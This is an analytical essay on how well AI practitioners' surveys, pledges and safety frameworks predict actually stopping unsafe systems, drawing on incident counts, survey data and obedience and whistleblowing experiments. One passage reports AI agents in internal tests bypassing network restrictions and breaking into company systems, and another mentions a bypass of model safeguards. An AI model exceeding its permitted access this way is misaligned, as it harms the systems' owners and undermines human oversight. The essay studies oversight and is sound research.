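# How Well Practitioner Surveys and Pledges Predict Who Will Stop an Unsafe AI System

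## What is being predicted, and how to tell whether a statement predicts it

People who work on artificial intelligence often say in public how dangerous they think it is and what they would do about it. They answer surveys, sign open letters and make promises, and the companies that employ them publish policies on when they would halt their own work. It is natural to treat all this as evidence about the future: if a system turns out to be unsafe, somebody who said they would act will act. The trouble is that many practitioners say so and few of them will ever be in a position to halt anything. (A practitioner, here, is a person who builds, tests, deploys or manages AI systems, in a company or in academia.)

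*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported that 31% of machine-learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 reported incidents in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different people and mostly different systems, and resigning is a different act from stopping a system. Comparing what people say with what they do requires specifying which statements and which actions are being compared.

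### Four kinds of statement

Statements of belief about risk are the weakest evidence of whether someone will stop an unsafe system. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development across the whole industry. The signatories did not commit to doing anything themselves, and explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, as well as research staff. A chief executive can suspend a project and a staff researcher usually can't, so what a signature might predict depends on the signatory's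 role. Polls often collect beliefs too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about what the industry should do, and researchers can hold it while continuing their own work.

A stated intention is what a person says they would do in a situation they are not yet in. The answers about resigning over autonomous weapons are stated intentions. Zhang and colleagues asked that question only of respondents who had already said they opposed the work, and the response options ranged from doing nothing to resigning but did not include halting the project.

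A pledge is a public promise by a person or organisation about future conduct. It differs from a stated intention mainly in that other people can hold the promiser to it. Some pledges are conditional and take effect only if enough others make or keep them. A May 2026 forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a conditional pledge for researchers to walk out of the leading laboratories, provisionally including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The post noted that earlier surveys had measured researchers' beliefs, and called for a new one on whether they would join.

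The last kind of statement is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a test result crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The company that publishes a framework has the power to stop its own systems, but it can also rewrite the framework.

### Kinds of stop

In the strict sense, a stop is an act that ends or suspends a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a test, a release or a deployed system because of a risk. This includes a developer's decision to withhold a release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perez counts both as stops.

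An individual employee can instead refuse a task, escalate a concern to a manager or a board, or leave the job. Surveys ask about these actions because an employee can take them without anyone's permission, but they are stops only in a loose sense, since the system may keep running. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race. The resignation itself left the company with one fewer employee. A resignation may still lead to a stop, by embarrassing the company or persuading colleagues, but the stop would be a separate event, which needs its own evidence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the same distinction. By their definition, being able to recommend a halt, request a delay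 or publish concerns does not give a person control.

Organisations often drop AI projects for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use "abandonment" for any decision to stop building or using an AI system. They collected 12 cases from 28 practitioners, who most often cited difficulties in development, followed by shortages of money, time or expertise. Counting all 12 as safety stops would make AI developers look far more cautious than they are.

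### What has to happen before anyone stops a system

Someone will stop an unsafe AI system only if they notice the problem, judge it serious, have the authority to act, and accept the consequences of acting.

It can be hard to notice that an AI system is unsafe. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. An engineer who had sincerely told a pollster in April that they would halt such a test would not have known there was a reason to halt it until the audit.

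People who notice the same thing can still judge it differently. In June 2026, the US government thought a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards on two Anthropic models justified suspending foreign nationals' access to them, but Anthropic thought the method was narrow and already known.

Stop authority here means the recognised right of a named person or body to halt work without first getting approval. It is of little use without a working means of halting the system. In 632 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, Perez judged that a stop had been possible in principle but that no one had the power or the technology to carry it out. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these. That count would be lower if harms from deepfakes and similar content, which Perez classed as gaps in legal authority, were treated as technical problems instead. For agentic systems,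 which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was usually the technology.

That leaves 340 incidents in which somebody could have stopped the system and nobody did. Authority isn't enough, as Perez illustrates with a case from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them and lost almost nothing by it, but none did. He died ten days later. A practitioner who halts a major training run stands to lose much more, in money, in the company's position against its rivals and perhaps in their own career.

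The chance of a stop is the product of the four chances, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a practitioner has a 50% chance of noticing a problem, a 50% chance of judging it serious, a 20% chance of having the authority to act, and a 60% chance of accepting the personal consequences. The chance of a stop is then 3%. If the chance of accepting the consequences rises to 90%, the chance of a stop rises only to 4.5%. Surveys usually measure judgement or willingness. A question that begins "suppose your organisation decided to..." describes the problem so the respondent doesn't have to notice it, leaves out authority, and asks about consequences the respondent doesn't actually face. So even if every respondent answers honestly, there can be very few stops.

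### Base rates

To judge what a statement adds, one first needs a base rate, which is how often stops happen in comparable cases, whatever anyone said beforehand. That rate depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. In the incidents that Perez studied, somebody stopped the system about 20% of the time. If the cases in which nobody could have stopped it are excluded, the figure is about 41% (241 stops against 340 unused opportunities). Chappidi and Singh searched a different public catalogue and found that fewer than 5% of its 2,109 entries involved abandoning an AI system. In their survey, however, practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they should not have, which would make abandonment the usual outcome.

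None of these four figures is the base rate for a frontier developer facing a dangerous model. Incident catalogues list things that went wrong, so they are less likely to include a system that was quietly stopped before it did harm, which lowers the measured rate. The 28 survey respondents were volunteers, and their projects mostly ended for reasons other than risk. All four figures also describe what happened to systems. The rate at which any particular employee stops one must be far lower, because many people work on each system and at most a few of them decide whether to stop it. The base rate for an individual practitioner therefore seems low, but nobody knows it with any precision.

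### How much a statement should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a base rate on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which people who would stop a system make the statement, divided by the rate among people who would not. The posterior odds are the odds one should assign, after hearing the statement, that the speaker would stop a system.

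The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of practitioners would really stop an unsafe system if the choice fell to them, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of those people say they would, and that 60% of the rest say so too, because it is the respectable answer and requires no sacrifice. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 9, a chance of about 14%. Counting people gives the same result: among 1,000 practitioners, 90 of the 100 who would stop the system say so, as do 540 of the 900 who would not, so 90 of the 630 people who say they would stop it actually would.

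Suppose 60% of the people who would stop an unsafe AI system have made some personal sacrifice, such as giving up a bonus to press a safety objection, and only 10% of other people have. The likelihood ratio is 6, so learning that someone has made such a sacrifice raises the chance that they would stop an unsafe system from 10% to 40%.

| What one learns (invented numbers) | Among those who would stop | Among the rest | Likelihood ratio | Chance of stopping, starting from 10% |
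|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says they would stop | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Does not say so | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Took the costly act | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Did not take it | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 5% |

The second row is easy to overlook. When nearly everyone gives the respectable answer of "yes," a "no" is much more informative than a "yes." So a survey of this kind may be better at identifying people who won't stop an unsafe system than people who will.

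A survey's headline percentage also isn't enough to work out the likelihood ratio. In the example, 63% of practitioners say they would stop an unsafe system. The figure would be the same if 63% of those who would actually stop it and 63% of everyone else said so, and then the answer would not help predict who would stop the system. To find out whether it does, someone has to follow respondents until some of them face the choice, or find a setting in which people have stated an intention and later acted. Two independent statements with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the 10% to 20%, but a person who signs a letter and then gives a similar answer in a poll has probably expressed the same attitude twice, so the second statement adds less evidence.

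### Screening and constraint

If people who sign a safety pledge turned out to stop unsafe systems more often than people who don't, that could have two explanations. The pledge might attract people who would have stopped them anyway (screening), or it might change what signers do (constraint), for instance by exposing them to shame if they break it.

Political scientists have debated this distinction in work on treaties. Starting from the finding that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the cause is the legal commitment or the conditions that led them to sign. She tested this on an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, on which Beth Simmons had published earlier work. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that the selection problem was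 real but disputed her statistical method. They also argued, rightly, it seems, that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint.

A pledge that only screens can still predict who will stop a system, but someone who wants more stops needs a pledge that constrains. Suppose 30 of 100 signers and 10 of 100 non-signers would stop a system (invented numbers again), and screening explains the whole gap. Persuading the non-signers to sign would then produce no additional stops, and once everyone had signed, a signature would no longer help predict who will stop a system. Campaigns that try to collect as many names as possible may be making their pledges less predictive without producing more stops, and may not notice.

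High compliance can also mislead when a promise requires little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with treaties because they wrote them to require little more than they would have done anyway. If a company promises to test its models before release and would have done so anyway, its keeping that promise is little evidence of what it would do if a test came back badly a week before a launch.

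### Why "unsafe" needs a definition beforehand

"She would stop an unsafe system" is nearly unfalsifiable, because her defenders can say the system was unsafe if she halts it and not unsafe enough if she lets it run. Scoring the prediction requires defining "unsafe" before the event, using something an outsider could observe.

"Stop" also needs a definition. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop because his rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, though many people would call it one. A temporary pause is a stop in the sense used here, but Chappidi and Singh would not count it because they leave out systems that the developer later reinstated. Classifying incidents is difficult even with written rules. Perez had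 two language models from rival companies classify every incident separately. Before he settled their disagreements, they agreed in about 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a preset level so that nobody has to decide during a panic. They add that the authority to stop a system is only a claim if no one has ever used or tested it. A statement about AI that someone could score would have the same form as the exchange's rule: "If an outside tester finds before the release date that the model can escape its test environment, the named head of safety will withhold the release until a retest fails to reproduce the escape."

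## What AI practitioners say they would do

No published survey of AI practitioners appears to have asked for a specific commitment to stop an unsafe system. The fullest evidence on what they intend to do still seems to be the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which collected responses in September and October 2019, before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed. Its questions about what respondents would do covered military work but not dangerous models.

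### Machine-learning researchers and military work, 2019

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They offered a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery, and 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

Each respondent saw questions about two of three military uses of AI, picked at random. The three were lethal autonomous weapons (which can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them), surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms for military logistics. Respondents first said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each application. Only those who opposed it were then asked the question about their own organisation, "Which, if any, of the following actions would you take?", and they could choose several.

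| Action | Weapons: opponents (225) | Weapons: all asked (306) | Surveillance: opponents (115) | Surveillance: all asked (289) | Logistics: opponents (40) | Logistics: all asked (281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 74% | 29% | 72% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 72% | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% | 52% | 7% |
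| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 27% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 34% | 13% | 22% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 36% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 33% | 13% | 25% | 4% |

The well-known 31% is therefore about 95 of the 306 people who saw the weapons question, not a share of all 524 respondents. The 306 include 81 people who didn't oppose the work and are counted, reasonably, as people who wouldn't resign over it.

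Respondents also had to tick the same box whether they would tell their manager that they might leave or would actually leave. The share who meant that they would leave is therefore at most 31% and could be much lower.

The answers look considered in some ways. About three quarters of opponents would avoid the project themselves for each application, but the share who would resign or threaten to falls from 42% for weapons to 27% for surveillance and 18% for logistics. People answering only to look principled probably wouldn't distinguish between the applications in this way. Part of the fall may reflect stronger feelings about weapons, since nearly four fifths of the opponents of weapons work opposed it strongly, compared with about half of the opponents of surveillance work.

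The respondents also don't seem to have weighed what they personally stood to lose. Opponents of weapons work were just as willing to speak to the media under their own names as anonymously, and slightly more of them chose resigning or threatening to resign than joining a protest. Someone worried about their job would normally prefer anonymity. Perhaps respondents thought an anonymous complaint would achieve less, but it seems at least as likely that retaliation didn't feel real to them when they were filling in a form.

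Zhang and colleagues' question about pre-publication review was the closest they came to asking about withholding AI work on grounds of harm. They defined this review as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior researchers, that could lead to a decision not to publish parts of the work. They found that 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise it. Because the question was about what institutions should do, the result doesn't show how many respondents would hold back a paper of their own.

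### Software developers and unethical code, 2018

Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) covers far more people, but they are less relevant because they include software developers of all kinds. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran the survey in January 2018, and over 100,000 developers took part. The survey had no fixed list of invitees, so it has no response rate in the usual sense. About 59% of those who answered said they would refuse to write unethical code, and over a third said it would depend on what the code was for. About 58% held upper management responsible for unethical code.

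The 59% is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents decide for themselves what counts as unethical, and few people will say they would do something they consider wrong. "It depends" may well be the more accurate answer, but it doesn't tell us what a respondent would do in a particular case. Developers were also unsure how they would report an ethical problem. This matters more for whether anything stops, because if a programmer declines to write a piece of code and tells nobody, a colleague can write it instead. And if most developers think upper management is responsible, many of them probably expect upper management to do the stopping too.

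### What the missing answers could change

More than four in five of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues invited didn't answer. The survey data can't show what these people would have said, but one can work out the lowest and highest figures that are possible for everyone invited. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who say they would act. The lowest figure assumes that every non-respondent would have said no, and the highest assumes that every one would have said yes:

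lowest possible share = *r* × *p*

highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, *r* = 0.17 and *p* = 0.31 imply only that between about 5% and 88% of the invited researchers would have said they would resign or threaten to.

The distance between the two limits is 1 − *r*, or 83 percentage points here, regardless of how people answered. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. The sampling error on 31% of 306 people is only about 5 points either way, so the margin of error usually reported with a poll leaves out most of the uncertainty.

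This calculation applies the 31% to all 524 respondents, which is reasonable because respondents were randomly chosen to see the weapons question. But it slightly overstates how many people reached the military questions, since some gave up before then. The three military applications were shown 876 times in total, and each person saw two, so about 438 people, or 14% of those invited, got that far. Using 438 people instead of 524 gives a range of 4% to 90%.

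The extremes are very unlikely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to say they would resign or threaten to, the overall share would be about 18%, and if they were one and a half times as likely it would be about 44%. Choosing between such figures requires some idea of who the non-respondents were. Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on a random sample of 446 of them. Fewer worked in academia (68%, against 80% of respondents) and fewer were doctoral students (20% against 33%). Their average h-index was higher, at about 20 against 14. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

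Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of worrying levels of response bias. That seems fair for demographics, but demographic data can't show whether people who care about the ethics of AI were more willing to answer. They did find that the researchers who didn't respond were more senior on average, which matters here because senior people are more likely to have a say in whether a project continues. Doctoral students, who made up a third of the respondents, are not a good group to ask about resigning.

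### An imagined trigger and no power to halt

Even if everyone had answered, the figures would still describe reactions to an imagined event. People often choose differently once the consequences are real, an effect called hypothetical bias.

The imagined event is also a poor match for an unsafe AI system. When an organisation decides to research autonomous weapons, staff have a definite decision to object to, and they object to the purpose of the work. Respondents in 2019 also had a recent example of such an objection, since Google staff had protested the year before against Project Maven, a US military contract. With a dangerous model, staff are more likely to have spent months on the work and to want it to succeed, and the evidence against the model may be a few ambiguous test results. Someone who sincerely says they would refuse weapons work could still talk themselves into one more week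 of testing. Conversely, an engineer with no objection to military logistics might be very quick to halt a model that had escaped its test environment.

The published tables don't show which respondents had any control over a project. Academics and industry researchers opposed weapons work about equally, but the tables don't break down intended actions by workplace. They therefore don't show whether the people who said they would resign were mostly at universities or at companies, where such work might plausibly come up.

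What one person's resignation achieves depends heavily on how many others resign, because a company can replace one engineer much more easily than five hundred. The question didn't specify how many others would resign, so some respondents may have pictured leaving with half their department and others leaving alone. The same researcher might honestly answer yes if picturing a group resignation and no if picturing resigning alone.

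### Why surveys of concern say so little about action

Most surveys of AI researchers since 2019 have asked them what they expect or fear. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent to its 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The figure was 10% when the question specifically concerned humanity losing control of advanced AI.

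O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) got a very different impression by asking a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked researchers in June and July 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human control. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, added that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry.

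O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts surveys are badly framed because they treat researchers as forecasters and ask them for the probability of one particular catastrophe. That complaint is reasonable, but their own question can miss researchers who take that catastrophe seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and so would not be counted in the 3%. The two results are compatible, and a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge how worried researchers are.

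The UCL team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take its survey. The published response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Two thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the world. Under the same bounds as before, the share of all invited authors who would agree is between about 3% and 99%.

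That answer on responsibility is the UCL result most relevant to what practitioners would do, but it is weak evidence. "The people who create AI systems" could mean the engineers, their managers or the company, and a respondent can hold all of them responsible after something goes wrong without intending to stop a system beforehand.

Very concerned people continue to build these systems, which is a stronger reason not to infer action from concern. Nolan quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right about seniority, the people with the most authority to halt a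 system are also the most worried, yet they mostly haven't used that authority.

A researcher who thinks that AI might kill everyone, and that a rival would build it less carefully, can see that concern as a reason to stay, so staying isn't necessarily hypocritical. Hubinger and Marks also work on making AI safer, so leaving would take them away from the work they presumably think is most urgent. Concern can therefore lead people to stay or to leave, and a survey that measures only concern can't predict which they will do.

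Concern about AI also becomes a weaker predictor of who would stop an unsafe system as more people share it. Sandle took the November 2026 poll on slowing frontier development as a sign that concern has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. If it has spread to people who would never stop a system, the likelihood ratio for concern is now closer to 1.

### Whether anyone has asked the staff of frontier companies

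The people best placed to stop a frontier model work at a few companies, and they make up a small part of each of these samples. About 35% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents worked in industry (some of them also in academia), and in the UCL survey only 23% worked in industry or government. Neither paper reports how many worked at the companies that now lead the field.

Academics' answers may not be a good guide to what people at frontier AI companies would do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems which improve AI research would set off explosive growth, and people who doubt a danger exists will presumably see fewer occasions to stop for it. The interviewees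 were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to make the companies more transparent, which would not require anyone to halt anything.

One survey does go directly to company insiders. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, worked with Coventry University to develop an anonymous questionnaire for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what keeps them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which disclosure channels exist. AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

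Those results could be more useful than another poll about extinction, because they would cover what happens between noticing a problem and getting someone to act on it. They would still be about raising an alarm, not halting a system. They will also be hard to generalise from. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so response rates for single companies may be difficult to work out. AIWI tries to keep outsiders from answering by controlling how people reach the survey and including questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

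*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026 that frontier staff be asked whether they would join a work stoppage, but nobody seems to have asked them. The proposed question improves on the 2019 one because it specifies how many others would be acting and replaces "resign or threaten to" with a definite act, leaving capabilities work for a set number of months.

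The same post helps explain why the survey hasn't happened. The organisers would have to confirm that respondents work at the companies without alerting their employers, and the post offers no risk-free way to do this. They would probably also need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner. Respondents in 2019 could tick "resign" without thinking about the practical barriers predicted in the post, such as losing a job, lacking the savings to go without pay, or having 60 days to find a new sponsor on an H-1B work visa.

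Frontier staff can be reached, since *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 of their signatures. No one knows how many of the signatories would also promise to walk out, and even a very low number would be useful to know. According to the forum post, if researchers were unwilling, that would count against leaving the industry to regulate itself. That seems right, provided the survey also recorded their reasons, so that staff who refuse because they think a walkout would fail can be distinguished from staff who don't think there is anything to stop.

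## How well stated intentions match what people do

Nobody has followed AI practitioners from a survey to a real decision, so the evidence comes from other settings where researchers measured both what people said they would do and what they did. Psychologists have staged awkward situations to compare the two, and economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay. People usually overstate what they would do or pay, by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of seven or more.

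### A request to deceive fellow students

The closest analogue to an employee's situation on an unsafe project is probably a Dutch experiment from 2012. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange asked students to write a message recruiting other students for a study of sensory deprivation (described in Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017, *On the dynamics of disobedience*). The experimenter made clear that the study was risky and that he meant to hide the risks from recruits. This is similar to asking an employee to write an enthusiastic launch announcement that leaves out worrying test results. A student could comply, refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

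Of the 149 students, 77% complied. A separate group of 138 predicted what they themselves would do and, according to the teaching-materials site Storyboard That, what a typical student at the university would do.

| Response | What students did | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for a typical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Refused | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Reported the experimenter | 9% | 65% | 37% |

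People might mispredict their own behavior because they think too well of themselves or because they underestimate how hard the situation is to resist. The last column suggests that both happen. The students predicted more compliance from their peers than from themselves, so self-flattery explains some of the error. But they still underestimated a typical student's compliance by 58 points, which self-flattery can't explain.

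Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo, randomly assigning 100 to each of six conditions. The experimenter said that 24 hours of isolation had given earlier participants anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he had forbidden some of them to leave. He said he now wanted to isolate people for 72 hours and that his career mattered more to him than their safety. In the basic version, 21% of students refused to write the message, and everyone who agreed wrote it as instructed. Of the students who only read a description of these events, 86% said they would refuse.

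The students had little to lose by refusing. The experimenter had already paid them their €4, and they had signed a form saying that they could withdraw without losing it. The prospect of an awkward moment with a stranger was enough to keep most of them from refusing, even though nearly everyone imagined refusing.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo warn that asking people "What would you do?" may itself have hinted that something was wrong and called for unusual action. This is a fair caution about the size of the gap between what people said they would do and what they did, but it applies equally to a survey about unsafe AI.

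The other conditions show how much the refusal rate depends on circumstances:

- It was 76% when two other participants, who were secretly working with the experimenter, objected and refused in the same room.
- It was 59% when writing the message also committed the student to a series of long meetings.
- It was 42% among students who had just turned down a professor's request to give false testimony against a colleague.
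- It was 26% when the experimenter merely mentioned that the previous student had refused, which is not reliably different from 21%.

When two people beside them refused, students behaved almost as readers of the description had predicted. Perhaps people who imagine refusing expect it to be about as easy as it is after someone else has refused. The result with the long meetings is less flattering to human nature, because refusals nearly tripled even though the meetings did not change the danger to others. One student called the research valuable and refused only because of the meetings.

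Almost everyone turned down the professor's request (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo dropped the five who agreed), so the higher refusal rate afterwards can't come from selecting more principled students. Refusing once seems to have made it easier to refuse again.

Personality mattered less than these circumstances. Students who refused scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on a scale of authoritarian attitudes than those who did not, so the two groups overlapped heavily. In Amsterdam, the personality measures did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported.

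### Forecasts by experts

The best-known failed forecast of this kind concerns Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. According to Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, psychiatric experts predicted that 1% would obey to the end, but about 65% did. The experts were predicting other people's behaviour and had no particular reason to flatter them, which again suggests they misjudged the situation. So replacing a survey of AI staff with a panel of psychologists guessing what the staff would do probably wouldn't help much.

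Other people's behavior influenced volunteers here too. After watching several others refuse, 90% refused, and after watching someone go to the maximum, 92% did the same.

In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the commands throughout, and the rest refused at some point. A forecast of 65% or 77% compliance in every setting would have been far too high for this experiment.

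### Imagined anger and actual fear

In the experiments above, participants risked nothing of value by refusing. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied a case where people did have something to lose. They asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, including whether people found them desirable. They told the women to write how they would react, not how they should. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, 16% said they would leave, and 6% said they would report him.

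Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised a research assistant's job, and male interviewers put the same questions to 25 of the women who applied. The women didn't know they were in an experiment. All 25 answered every question, and none left or reported the interviewer. Thirty-six percent asked why he had put those questions to them, but four in five of those waited until the end of the interview, when they had a chance to ask questions.

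With only 25 applicants, the true refusal rate may not be zero. If 10% of such applicants would refuse, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no refusals. But the true rate can't plausibly be near 68%. The applicants were also slightly older than the women in the other group and presumably wanted the job more. That second difference isn't really a flaw, since having something to lose is part of what separates a real interview from an imagined one.

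Of the women imagining the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid, but of those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Applicants who were more afraid in the actual interview were less likely to confront the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger had no detectable relationship with confrontation. Among the women who only imagined the interview, those who expected to feel angrier were more likely to say they would confront the interviewer.

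This may explain the odd finding in the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that opponents of weapons work were as willing to speak out under their own names as anonymously. Someone who imagines objecting to a project feels the anger that would make them object, but not the fear that would make them prefer anonymity.

### Reporting wrongdoing at work

Research on whistleblowing is closer to the workplace, but most of it measures only intentions, because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, mentions one team that took four years to find and contact 127 of them.

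Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to blow the whistle than with whistleblowing itself. So a factor that seems to predict whistleblowing in a survey may predict little in practice.

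Part of this is probably statistical. Intention studies typically give everyone the same scenario, while real cases vary widely and end in a yes or a no. These differences add noise, which weakens correlations even when people's motives are the same. Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Oelrich uses, offers another explanation. In this theory, people base their intentions partly on how much control they expect to have, and their behaviour departs from those intentions when they have more or less control than they expected. For example, an employee may sincerely intend to report fraud but not do so after learning that the hotline goes to the manager who committed it.

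Oelrich compared intention and behaviour in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Employees who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report an imagined case. His averages imply that about 43% of the 233 employees who had suspected wrongdoing reported it, far more than the 9% in Amsterdam.

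The employees who imagined a case averaged 3.35 on a five-point scale. If we treat the five points as equal steps from 0% to 100%, their average is about 59%, or 1.4 times the actual rate. This conversion is crude. People may also remember their past conduct too favorably, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Still, the gap for these ordinary employees describing their own workplaces is much smaller than in the staged experiments.

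Fear of retaliation was linked to a drop in reporting about four times as large in real cases as in imagined ones. By the same rough conversion, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale went with a drop of 8 percentage points in the share of people who reported a real case, and 2 points in the share who said they would report an imagined one. This difference was clear in Oelrich's main analysis but not in every alternative he tried. Position in the company hierarchy had no detectable effect on reporting in either kind of case.

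Oelrich concludes that the same factors drive intentions and actions, and that intention surveys are usable as long as nobody takes the effect sizes literally. That seems reasonable for someone designing a reporting system, but it doesn't help much with forecasting how many people will act, because that forecast depends on the effect sizes.

Studies also disagree about which factors people misjudge. Oelrich found that employees underrate the influence of retaliation and perhaps of company compliance programmes. But Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which people expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. Participants also predicted poorly how much loyalty and concern for others mattered.

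### Estimates from willingness to pay

Economists have the largest body of evidence on hypothetical bias, because they often need to value things that nobody sells, such as a protected forest. They ask people what they would pay, and in some experiments they also collect the money from a comparable group. The usual measure is a ratio:

hypothetical bias ratio = average amount people say they would pay ÷ average amount they pay

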